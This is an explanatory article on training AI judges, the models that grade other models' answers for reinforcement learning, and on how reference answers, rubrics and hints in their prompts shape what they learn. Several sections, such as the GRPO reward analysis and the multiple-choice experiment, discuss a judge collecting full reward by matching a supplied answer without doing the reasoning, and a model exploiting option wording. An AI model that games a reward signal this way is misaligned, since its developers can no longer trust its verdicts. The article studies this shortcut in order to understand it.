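# Reference answers and rubrics in the training prompts of AI judges

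## What a judge can be shown during training

In work on large language models, a judge is a model that reads a question and one or more answers and gives a verdict. The verdict can be a preferred answer, a score, or "correct" or "incorrect", and many judges write out some reasoning first. The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to rate chatbots in place of people because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

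Judges have since moved from ranking finished models to training new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Sometimes a short program can calculate the reward by running tests on code or comparing the last number of a maths solution with the known one. But many questions have answers that such rules can't check. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, looked at real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. A judge can score the other answers, since its verdict converts easily into a number. A judge used this way is also called a generative reward model, to distinguish it from a scalar reward model, which outputs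 a number and no text. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, lists two further roles: picking the best of several answers when a model is in use, and filtering training data.

Judging has two main formats. A pairwise judge reads two answers and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a score or a correct/incorrect verdict. Pairwise judging makes small differences easier to see, but the verdict can flip when the two answers swap places (position bias), and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so eight answers make 28 pairs. The extra comparisons matter when the verdicts are used as rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a model against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as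 training it against a pointwise one. Pointwise judging takes less compute and avoids position bias, though two answers may get the same score.

A small example will serve for everything that follows. This is a pairwise prompt with nothing in it beyond the question and the two answers:

```
Decide which answer is better. Give your reasons, then end with A or B.

Question: A café buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5 eggs.
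          How many whole eggs are left?
Answer A: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79. So 79 eggs are left.
Answer B: 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 5 = 77. So 77 eggs are left.
```

Answer A is right. A judge given only this prompt is reference-free. To reach the verdict reliably, it has to do the multiplication, or at least notice that one of the two products is wrong. This is harder than it looks. Zheng and colleagues give a case in which GPT-4 endorsed a total of $295 for a bookshop bill, even though it had correctly calculated $280 when asked the question alone.

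### Two ways of training a judge

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each prompt with a complete written judgment. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of that judgment more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained pointwise judges of maths solutions this way. Each target judgment was a step-by-step check that ended in "Yes" or "No", and they used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

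Written judgments to train on are hard to get, because most datasets record which answer is better without a usable critique. A developer can get critiques from people, from a stronger model, or from the judge itself. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the judge's own output in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, with 2.5 million training examples. For each example, they sampled four judgments from the current version of the judge and kept one at random from those with the right verdict. They discarded the example if all four were wrong, then fine-tuned the judge on the judgments they had kept.

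Reinforcement learning needs no written judgments, only a label that gives the right verdict. The judge writes its own reasoning, ends with a verdict, and receives an outcome reward, meaning a reward that depends only on whether the verdict matches the label:

reward = 1 if verdict = label, otherwise 0

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way to train judges. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 for a wrong verdict instead of 0. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tests a stricter version that rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders of the same pair. It even trains a pointwise judge on pairwise labels, by having the judge score the two answers separately and rewarding it when the better one gets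 the higher score. None of these rewards depends on the reasoning, so a judgment that reaches "A" by multiplying 7 by 12 gets the same reward as one that reaches "A" by a lucky guess.

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the judge writes several judgments, and GRPO scores each one against the average of its group:

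advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge writes five judgments on the egg question, three ending in A and two in B. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.6. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Every token in a judgment carries the same advantage, and training makes the tokens of above-average judgments more probable and those of below-average judgments less probable. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns almost nothing from the example, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A penalty also keeps the judge close to an earlier copy of itself, which papers on GRPO call the "reference model". This term is unrelated to reference answers.

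### References, rubrics and checklists

A reference answer is one that the developer considers correct or excellent and includes in the judge's prompt. It may be a short answer such as "79", a worked solution, or a paragraph by an expert. The school maths references that Su and colleagues held out for testing averaged between 34 and 54 words. A model can also write the reference. Zhang and colleagues accepted any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. A judge that has a reference answer in its prompt when it gives its verdict is called a reference-guided judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this format for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

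A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as a set of criteria c₁ to c_K. In the simplest scheme the judge scores the answer on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results:

reward = w₁ · score on c₁ + … + w_K · score on c_K

Some rubrics apply to every question, such as a general demand for accuracy and clarity; others belong to a single question. A checklist is a rubric made of yes/no items. For the egg question it might read:

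```
1. Does the answer multiply the boxes by the eggs in each box?   (weight 1)
2. Does it subtract the broken eggs?                             (weight 1)
3. Is every calculation correct?                                 (weight 2)
```

Answer A scores 4 and Answer B scores 2. The judge still has to do the arithmetic to check the third item. If that item were "Does the answer give 79?", the checklist would contain the reference answer, so a reader can't tell from the word "rubric" alone how much help the judge had.

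A generated rubric is a set of criteria that a model writes. The model can be a separate generator or the judge itself. Some papers use other words for these criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues, for example, use "principles" for the criteria that their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes for each question before it starts its critique. References, rubrics and hints about the right verdict are all aids, meaning extra material that helps a judge reach its verdict.

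### Four places where an aid can enter

Two papers can both report that they "used reference answers" and mean quite different things. What matters is who reads the aid, and when.

**In the prompt at training and at test.** The judge always has the aid. With a reference answer, the egg prompt gains one line, and it keeps that line for good:

```
Decide which answer is better. Give your reasons, then end with A or B.

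Question: A café buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5 eggs.
          How many whole eggs are left?
Reference answer: 79
Answer A: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79. So 79 eggs are left.
Answer B: 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 5 = 77. So 77 eggs are left.
```

The judge that Su and colleagues trained is a pointwise version of this. It reads the question, an expert's reference and the last line of the candidate answer, and outputs 1 or 0. The format is the same in training and when the judge later provides rewards, so it always has a reference. However, someone has to supply that reference for every question it judges.

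**In the prompt at training only.** The judge learns on the prompt with the reference line and then works on the bare one:

```
Training prompt:  question, reference answer (79), Answer A, Answer B
Test prompt:      question, Answer A, Answer B
```

A judge trained with reference answers may later have to grade without them, either by design or because the new questions have none. In a milder variant called reference drop, the developer removes the reference answer from a random share of the training examples, so that the judge practices grading both with and without one.

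**The aid can be used to produce the label or the written reasoning, and then removed.** The judge in training reads a prompt without it. In the simplest case, the aid produces only the label. A script compares the reference answer, 79, with the final number in each response and records "A". Whitehouse and colleagues built some of their training pairs this way. For 5,000 competition maths problems, they chose as the worse response one that did not lead to the known answer. Their prompt template has slots for the question and the two responses, but not for the known answer. In *JURIST* (2026), a judge of computer code, the labels come from running each candidate program on test cases.

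A judge's training label can be computed from a known answer that the judge never saw. This is easy to miss because such papers mention "verifiable" rewards and "gold" answers throughout. In the egg example, the label is "A" and the outcome reward is the same whether or not the prompt contains the number 79, but a judge shown that number gets very different training from one that isn't. Xu and colleagues used both arrangements within one dataset. They graded up to 20 model-written responses per question against the known answer and turned the results into training examples. Their verification examples come in two forms, one with a reference response beside the candidate and one without.

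An aid can also help to produce the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues wanted step-by-step checks on which to fine-tune their judge. They could have kept whatever checks ended in the right "Yes" or "No", but a coin toss gets that right half the time, so many of the surviving checks would have been poor. They gave the model that wrote the checks a reference solution:

```
Check this answer step by step, then say whether it is correct.

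Question: A café buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5 eggs.
          How many whole eggs are left?
Reference solution: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79.
Answer: 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 5 = 77. So 77 eggs are left.
```

The output might be "7 × 12 is 84, so the first step is wrong. No." Before fine-tuning, they deleted the reference solution from the prompt and kept the check. Hinted sampling goes further by giving the judge the right verdict while it writes the reasoning it will later be trained on. In the egg example, the extra line would be "The better answer is A". Liu, Wang and colleagues used such hints in the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, because their models seldom reached the right verdict on some questions without help.

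Training-only aids, which much of the literature calls privileged information, are present in training and absent at test. The term covers both prompts that lose their reference line at test and aids that only shaped the data. Hong and colleagues' method is close to the border between the two because the same model serves as a teacher that reads the aid and a student that never does. The teacher reads an annotator's short reason for preferring one answer (such as "B gets the multiplication wrong"), while the student writes its judgment from the bare prompt. Training pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, except at the positions where the reason most narrows the teacher's choice of next token.

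**Written by the judge itself.** Nobody supplies anything, and the prompt asks the judge to make its own aid:

```
First work out the answer yourself and list what a good answer needs.
Then decide which answer is better, and end with A or B.
```

Question: A café buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5 eggs.
          How many whole eggs are left?
Answer A: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79. So 79 eggs are left.
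Answer B: 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 5 = 77. So 77 eggs are left.
```

Whitehouse and colleagues prompt the judge to write criteria and, where it helps, a reference answer in its reasoning before the verdict. Zheng and colleagues first had the judge, GPT-4, answer the question without seeing the candidates, then pasted its answer into the judging prompt as the reference. This prompt looks just like the one with the supplied "79", but if GPT-4 had multiplied wrongly, the line would have read "Reference answer: 77" and pointed to the wrong candidate. Xu and colleagues avoid judge-written references because of such errors and because writing an answer can be harder than checking one.

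When the prompt includes the reference answer, 79, a judge can grade a response to the egg question by checking whether the numbers match, and an outcome reward gives full credit for doing so. Without the reference answer, the judge has to work out 7 × 12. Does training with the reference answer teach the judge to compare answers instead of reasoning for itself, and what happens to its verdicts when the reference answer is missing?

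## Why a reference changes what the judge has to learn

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prometheus* that a reference answer makes the judge's task easier. They trained an open model with 13 billion parameters to grade long answers from 1 to 5, and each training example included a rubric and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Without the reference, they argue, a judge has to work out what a good answer would be as well as assess the answer it is given. A model that can't solve a problem will struggle with the first task and so probably with the second. With the reference in the prompt, the judge can concentrate on comparing the candidate with it. When Kim and colleagues retrained a smaller version of the judge with one component missing at a time, leaving out the reference hurt its performance the most. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also supports this argument, since models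 that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

The same observation also supports the opposing argument. If the reference spares the judge from solving the problem, then training with the reference gives it no practice in solving. A judge can earn full reward by matching final numbers without learning to multiply, so it may perform poorly when the reference is removed.

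Both arguments assume that comparing is easier than judging from scratch. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the two tasks formally. A judge without a reference must decide whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers, which may be large, while a judge with a reference only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to that reference. On competition maths problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given a reference agreed almost perfectly with the true labels (0.97 after correcting for chance), much more closely than a model about 400 times its size that had no reference.

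Chandak and colleagues also give some reason to think that a model will learn a shortcut in training if there is one. They fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests with the question hidden. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score 10%, it reached 41%, against 23% for the same model without the fine-tuning. Something in the wording of the options indicated the answer, and the model learned to use it from the labels alone. But a judge in training sees the question, so this result doesn't show whether it would ignore the question and rely on the reference.

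### Judging as hidden solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge without a reference solves the question again, openly or implicitly, and checks whether the candidate agrees with its own result. They wanted to know whether a judge could replace an answer key in a system that repeatedly revises an AI agent's written instructions and keeps the revisions that raise the agent's score.

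Their model covers questions with one correct answer out of k possible answers. It makes three assumptions:

1. The judge forms its own answer, which is right with probability c. They call c the judge's competence. The candidate's answer has no influence on the one the judge forms.
2. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts the candidate if it matches the judge's own answer, and otherwise rejects it.

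Suppose the egg question comes with four options, 77, 79, 84 and 89, and the judge has a competence of 0.6. It arrives at 79 with probability 0.6 and at each of the others with probability 0.4/3, or 0.133. If the candidate says 79, the judge accepts it whenever it has got the sum right, so with probability 0.6. If the candidate says 77, the judge accepts it only when it has made the same mistake, with probability 0.133. In general:

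probability of accepting a right answer = c

probability of accepting a wrong answer = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Here it is (0.6 + 0.867)/2 = 0.733. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, the measure that Chen and colleagues use. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected value of 0.5.

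The formulas imply that a judge does better than chance only if c > 1/k. With four options and a competence of 0.25, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, at a rate of 0.25 each, so its verdicts carry no information. With free-text answers, k is effectively infinite and two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so balanced accuracy rises to (1 + c)/2, or 0.8 for a judge with c = 0.6.

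These values are best read as upper limits, because random noise in the scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5 and shared mistakes also lower it. If 77 is such an easy mistake to make that the judge gives that answer whenever it is wrong, it accepts the candidate's 77 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.133, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.6. A judge can therefore exceed the 1/k threshold and still be useless if it shares the candidate's mistakes often enough.

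### Testing the model

To test the limit, Chen and colleagues had to measure competence separately from judging. They gave each judge the questions alone and counted unfinished attempts as failures. Counting them this way lowered Claude Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 84% to 62.6%.

They also had to control for question difficulty. A judge that gives high scores to every answer to an easy question, without reading it, will appear to have some skill, because right answers are more common on easy questions. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids this problem. They could do this for research maths and factual questions but not for GPQA, where they had only one answer per question.

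| Task | Judge | Competence | Predicted upper limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths, 5 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

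Four of the five results fall within the limit. The exception is Haiku on GPQA, the task with no correction for difficulty, and the lack of a correction tends to inflate the AUC. Chen and colleagues add that reading a candidate's reasoning may help a weaker judge solve the question, which would make it more competent when judging than when working alone. Haiku scored low on factual questions, where it was judging its own answers. Making the same mistakes as judge that it made when answering would explain the low score, although noise could too.

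Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the maths questions, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual questions, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. These figures test the formula less well because they aren't corrected for difficulty. Two of the judges, with competences of 0.33 and 0.35, reached AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75 on factual questions, although the formula allows only about 0.67. The correction for Claude judges on that task was 0.12 to 0.19, which would remove the excess if it applies equally to the other judges.

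Finally, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which revisions to keep. A judge with an AUC clearly above chance accepted no harmful revisions, though it rejected 44% of the good ones. Two judges that had failed the test accepted 33% and 50% of the harmful ones. Even the better judge did not produce a better final agent than accepting revisions at random. This was a pilot, with two or three runs per condition.

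### How closely real judges fit

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that judges solve questions for themselves. The reasoning of judges without a reference showed that they tended to write their own solutions and compare them with the answers they were judging. On hard problems, when a judge rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. The model predicts that correct answers will be rejected in this way.

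It does less well on wrong answers. Under the second assumption, it shouldn't matter which model wrote a wrong answer, but Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only 17% of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can catch without solving the problem. Strong models more often make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also tend to give the same wrong answers, especially when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

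A bigger problem for the model is that judges often misjudge answers to questions they can solve. If the first and third assumptions held, a judge that knew the answer would never misjudge a candidate. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges' ability to solve questions with their ability to judge answers to the same questions, using three datasets. Controlling for whether the candidate was right, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 judge-dataset pairs and never above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro questions that they could answer themselves, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% when the candidate was wrong. GPT-4 made the same kind of error with the bookshop bill. When Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average,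 which suggests that the judges had not been making full use of their ability to solve the questions.

Judges also tend to err toward leniency, whereas a judge that accepts only what matches its own answer should be too strict. In the worked example, such a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, so it would pass about 37% of an even mix of right and wrong answers. Lin and colleagues found that judges marked more answers correct than really were. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise found that judges without a reference default to generous ratings, since most responses look strong in isolation. Implicit re-solving is therefore a reasonable account of what a careful judge would have to do, but many judges do only part of it and assume that whatever they haven't checked is correct.

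### What the reward favours

Chen and colleagues study judges that have already finished training. The consequence for training described below is an inference from their model, not a result they report.

Suppose the earlier judge, with a competence of 0.6 and four options, is trained with an outcome reward on an even mix of right and wrong candidates. Without a reference, the judge always earns the reward when it solves the question correctly. When it solves the question wrongly, it earns nothing if the candidate is right, but earns the reward two times in three if the candidate is wrong, because its mistake usually differs from the candidate's. Overall, a wrong solution earns the reward a third of the time. Solving correctly therefore adds 0.67 to the expected reward, so training pushes the judge towards it.

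Now suppose the prompt includes a reference answer, and comparing final answers gives the right verdict 98% of the time. A judge that compares earns an average reward of about 0.98, whether or not it could have solved the question. Solving the question adds almost nothing to that reward, takes more tokens, and gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

GRPO makes the difference larger because it learns almost nothing from a group of judgments that are all right or all wrong. If each of eight judgments is right with probability 0.98, all eight are right with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, so most training prompts contribute almost nothing. At 73.3% accuracy, all eight are right only 8% of the time. The judge also won't learn much about solving problems from the few mixed groups that remain in the reference-guided case, since good and bad judgments there differ mostly in whether the comparison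 with the reference went well.

An accuracy of 98% is plausible for short answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the true answers to olympiad problems, graded almost identically to human evaluators. Accuracy is lower on more varied answers. Xu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B, one of the models they started from, on two sets of answers with references. It judged 92% of the ordinary set correctly and 84% of the hard set.

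| Accuracy of the verdicts | Chance that all eight are right |
|---|---|
| 98%, assumed for easy comparisons | 85% |
| 92%, gpt-oss-20B with references, ordinary set | 51% |
| 84%, gpt-oss-20B with references, hard set | 24% |
| 73.3%, the worked example without a reference | 8% |

When it is difficult to compare a response with the reference, the judge still has plenty to learn from GRPO training, but much of what it learns will be how to make that comparison.

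All these percentages treat the eight judgments as independent, which they aren't. The same model is reading the same prompt, so if it misses the candidate's mistake once, it will probably miss it again. Even different models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Correlation between judgments makes unanimous groups more common with or without a reference. In the worked example, treating right and wrong candidates separately raises the 8% to about 17%, because the judge is much more reliable at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones. At the extreme, a judge could be always right on 73.3% of prompts and always wrong on the rest, and then every group would be unanimous. The numbers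 illustrate the direction of the effect but aren't estimates of its size.

There are two further reasons for caution. With a weak training signal, the judge doesn't improve at solving problems, but it doesn't necessarily forget how. A capable model might keep its old ability through reference-guided training, especially as GRPO penalises it for drifting from its starting point. The point about unanimous groups also doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the judge learns from a correct judgment even when all the others were correct too. If the written judgments used for fine-tuning work through the problem and use the reference only as a check, the judge has examples of solving to imitate.

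### Where the argument weakens

Some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply two proposed factors together. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which a reference is a hindrance. If the task is to draw a graph (a network of points and links) that contains a cycle, a judge can look for the cycle. Comparing the drawing with a reference graph takes more work, and a mismatch doesn't show that the drawing is wrong, because many other graphs contain cycles. Chen and colleagues leave such cases out of their model for this reason, along with answers that a judge can reject on the units alone. A judge has an easy and reliable way to check these answers without a reference, so removing it should make little difference.

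The argument is also weaker for open-ended tasks, because comparing an answer with the reference stops giving the right verdict. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Without the article, a correct reference summary did not help (balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it). Giving judges the article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that point to real errors, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can pick out different facts, so a difference from the reference is poor evidence of a mistake. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. These judges had no special training, but the result suggests that an outcome reward on summaries would penalise a judge for relying on the reference.

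That seems to conflict with *Prometheus*, where the tasks were open-ended and the reference mattered most. The way Kim and colleagues built their data may explain part of the conflict. GPT-4 wrote the answers at every score level, including two for the top score, one of which became the reference. Similarity to the reference was probably a better guide to the score in that dataset than it would be among answers from many different writers.

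A rubric's effect on training depends on what its criteria contain. The training argument applies unchanged to a checklist item that includes the 79, but not to one that leaves the arithmetic to the judge, because a judge that can't multiply will still lose reward. Kumar and colleagues found a similar division when they varied what a judge could see. Stating the requirements for an answer reduced false alarms the most, but the whole improvement in finding real errors came from showing the judge the source material. A rubric that only states requirements can stop a judge from complaining about things that don't matter, but it can't supply the facts or working the judge needs to find an error. A judge trained with such a rubric still has a reason to learn to work those out.

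## Judges trained and tested with and without references

If training with reference answers keeps a judge from learning to evaluate answers on its own, the harm should show when the references are removed. The natural test is to train two judges on the same questions, one with references in its prompts and one without, and then have both judge new answers with and without references.

The most important comparison is between the two judges on bare prompts, meaning prompts without a reference. Training with references has damaged a judge if it does worse on bare prompts than a judge trained without references. A drop from the judge's own performance with references doesn't necessarily show damage, because the task is harder without them.

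### All four combinations

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained judges with and without reference answers and tested each judge both ways. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of 3,500 pairs of answers, and tested it on 5,000 other pairs. The questions came from public instruction datasets, and most of the answers came from 11 open models. GPT-4 had judged every pair twice, once with a reference answer and once without.

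In the table, agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge's verdict (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) matched GPT-4's. Consistency is the percentage on which the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The last row shows the results for reference drop.

| Training | Agreement, tested without a reference | Consistency, tested without | Agreement, tested with a reference | Consistency, tested with |
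|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.87 | 73.45 | 73.09 | 67.75 |
| With references | 75.69 | 73.40 | 80.15 | 81.23 |
| Reference drop | 76.86 | 77.13 | 80.35 | 81.24 |

On bare prompts, the judge trained with references did about as well as the judge trained without them. Their agreement rates differed by 0.18 percentage points, or nine pairs out of 5,000. When a reference was available, training with references helped a great deal.

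Zhu and colleagues write that judges trained without references perform poorly with them, "and vice versa". They call this format bias, meaning that a judge works well only in the prompt format it was trained on. Their figures support only the first half of this claim. The judge trained without references lost 2.78 points of agreement and 5.70 points of consistency when it was given them. The judge trained with references lost 4.46 points of agreement when they were removed, but that only brought it down to the level of the judge trained without them.

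In one example of format bias, two judges scored two answers to a request for a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. One answer rambles and ends with advice on pet behaviour, while the other just says that Leonardo da Vinci made the painting. When the prompt had no reference, the judge trained without references gave the rambling answer 4 and the short one 7, while the judge trained with references gave them 2 and 1. When the prompt included a reference, the judge trained with references preferred the short answer, while the judge trained without them gave the rambling one 8 and the short one 2.

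In both failures the judge chose the answer that came first, so position bias could explain them equally well. Both judges showed more position bias when the test format differed from the training format. For the judge trained without references, the share of pairs on which the verdict shifted to favour whichever answer came first rose from 19.83% without a reference to 29.44% with one. For the judge trained with references, it rose from 11.55% with a reference to 20.89% without one, close to the other judge's 19.83%.

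Three judges from other developers also did worse with a reference in the prompt. GPT-3.5's agreement fell from 73.83% to 71.46%, PandaLM-7B's from 68.61% to 63.77%, and Auto-J-13B's from 74.86% to 72.90%. PandaLM-7B's consistency dropped by almost 20 points. Weaker judges seem to need training to use a reference, and without it a reference can make their judgments worse.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training with references encourages a judge to rely on outside knowledge, and that training without them pushes it to use what it already knows. The judge trained with references does follow them. In one example, a fuller version of JudgeLM compared answers to a riddle about how many birds stay in a tree after someone shoots one of them. It preferred "four" when that was the reference answer and "none" when the reference was changed to match. But the results on bare prompts give no sign that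 learning to follow a reference weakened the judge's use of its own knowledge.

### How much weight the tie can bear

The tests measure agreement with GPT-4, but Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether they scored each test format against the judgments GPT-4 made with references or those it made without them. This matters because GPT-4 gave different scores and judgments for most pairs once it had the reference. If they scored the bare-prompt tests against GPT-4's bare-prompt judgments, the judge trained with references was at a disadvantage because it had learned from the other set, and the tie understates how well it did. If they used the reference-guided judgments throughout, that judge had an advantage and may have done worse than the tie suggests. They also rechecked the test set by hand, which may have reduced the difference between the two sets.

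Measuring consistency requires no labels, so it avoids this problem, though a judge can be consistently wrong. On bare prompts, the two judges are again nearly tied, with 73.40% consistency for the one trained with references and 73.45% for the one trained without.

The way the pairs were built also makes the reference look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues added the reference answer to the pool from which they drew the pairs, so in some pairs one candidate was a copy of the reference. A judge with the reference in its prompt could simply look for the match. Because this shortcut was easy to learn in training, it is more surprising that the judge trained with references did so well without them.

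JudgeLM gives its two scores first and explains them afterwards, so that users in a hurry can skip the explanation. This means it can't work out 7 × 12 in writing before it scores the answers, and has to do any solving internally before it writes the first score. Since neither judge could write out a solution before scoring, the experiment can't show whether references teach a judge to stop doing so.

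Zhu and colleagues trained a version that explained before scoring, but only without references. Its agreement was 75.54%, slightly below the 75.87% of the version that scored first. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict did not make this kind of model more accurate, so skipping that step would hurt it less than it would hurt a current model that solves hard problems well.

The test questions are also poorly suited to testing the theory. The argument for damage is strongest when problems are hard to solve but their final answers are easy to compare, as in maths, but only 250 of the 5,000 questions were mathematical. Writing tasks, recommendations and personal matters were all more common. On the maths questions, the largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, reached 86.45% agreement without a reference and 86.81% with one, a difference of about one question.

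### Reference drop and the cost of mixing formats

The judge trained with reference drop had the highest agreement in both columns of the table, but it led the judge trained in the matching format by only 0.99 points without a reference and 0.20 with one. When Zhu and colleagues removed a reference from a training prompt, they also replaced GPT-4's judgment with the one it had written without the reference, so the judge learned each format from judgments written in that format.

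They repeated part of this with LLaMA-7B, an earlier model not tuned for chat, again on 3,500 examples. The judge trained on pairs shown in both orders, but without references, reached 72.41% agreement on prompts without references. When references and reference drop were added to the training, it reached 75.01%. At this scale, some training with references seems to have improved judging without them.

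The full-sized judges show the opposite. Zhu and colleagues trained plain judges on 100,000 examples without references, and also trained judges on 100,000 examples with their complete recipe, which combines references, reference drop and swapped answer orders. They report both sets of results separately and don't compare them, but both include tests on bare prompts:

| Judge size | Agreement, plain training without references | Agreement, complete recipe |
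|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 83.71 | 81.11 |
| 13 billion | 85.87 | 84.33 |
| 33 billion | 90.06 | 89.03 |

At all three sizes, when tested without references, the judge trained partly with references agreed with GPT-4 less often than the judge trained without them. The gap was 2.60 points for the smallest judge and 1.03 for the largest. Swapping the answer orders probably didn't cause this, since it raised agreement from 75.87% to 76.51% in the small experiment. The complete recipe improved consistency at every size, by 0.95 to 3.43 points.

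A likely explanation is that the judges had fewer bare prompts to learn from. In the complete recipe, each example that keeps its reference replaces one without a reference. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored close to the 81.43% that plain training reached with only 30,000 examples. If this is right, the judge learned less about bare prompts from the examples with references than it would have from the examples they replaced, but they didn't damage what it had learned from the others.

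It would also explain why the small experiment showed no loss. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions. A judge's first few thousand examples probably teach it the basics of the task, which are the same with or without a reference. The difference between the formats may matter only after that. This comparison changes several things at once and relies on both sets of tests having the same labels, so it is weaker evidence than the four-way experiment. It is still a reason not to assume that the tie at 3,500 examples would hold for judges trained on far more data.

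In another test, Zhu and colleagues hid the reference inside an unrelated paragraph and asked the trained 33-billion-parameter judge to use the whole paragraph as its reference. Agreement fell from 89.32% with a clean reference to 87.78% with a 50-word paragraph and 85.59% with a 400-word one. They treat this as a success because the judge could still find the answer. But even with the 50-word paragraph, agreement was below the 89.03% that the same judge reached with no reference. Different labels could account for this gap.

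### What the Prometheus ablation compares

In the *Prometheus* ablation, Kim and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge with one component missing at a time. They measured the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the target scores, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. The results look at first like strong evidence that judges need references in training.

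| Missing component | Correlation on new rubrics | Correlation on Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Written feedback before the score | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Kim and colleagues don't state outright whether the judges saw references at test, and the meaning of these figures depends on it. Their advice to users implies that the judge trained without references was also tested without them, because they cite this ablation as evidence about grading with no reference. In that case the ablation compares a judge that always had references with one that never did, like the comparison between 80.15% and 75.87% in JudgeLM. It then can't separate the effect of training with references from the effect of having them at test, where they make grading easier. If that judge did receive references at test, its low score might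 only reflect an unfamiliar prompt. Either way, the ablation doesn't include a judge trained with references and tested without them, which is the combination that matters most here.

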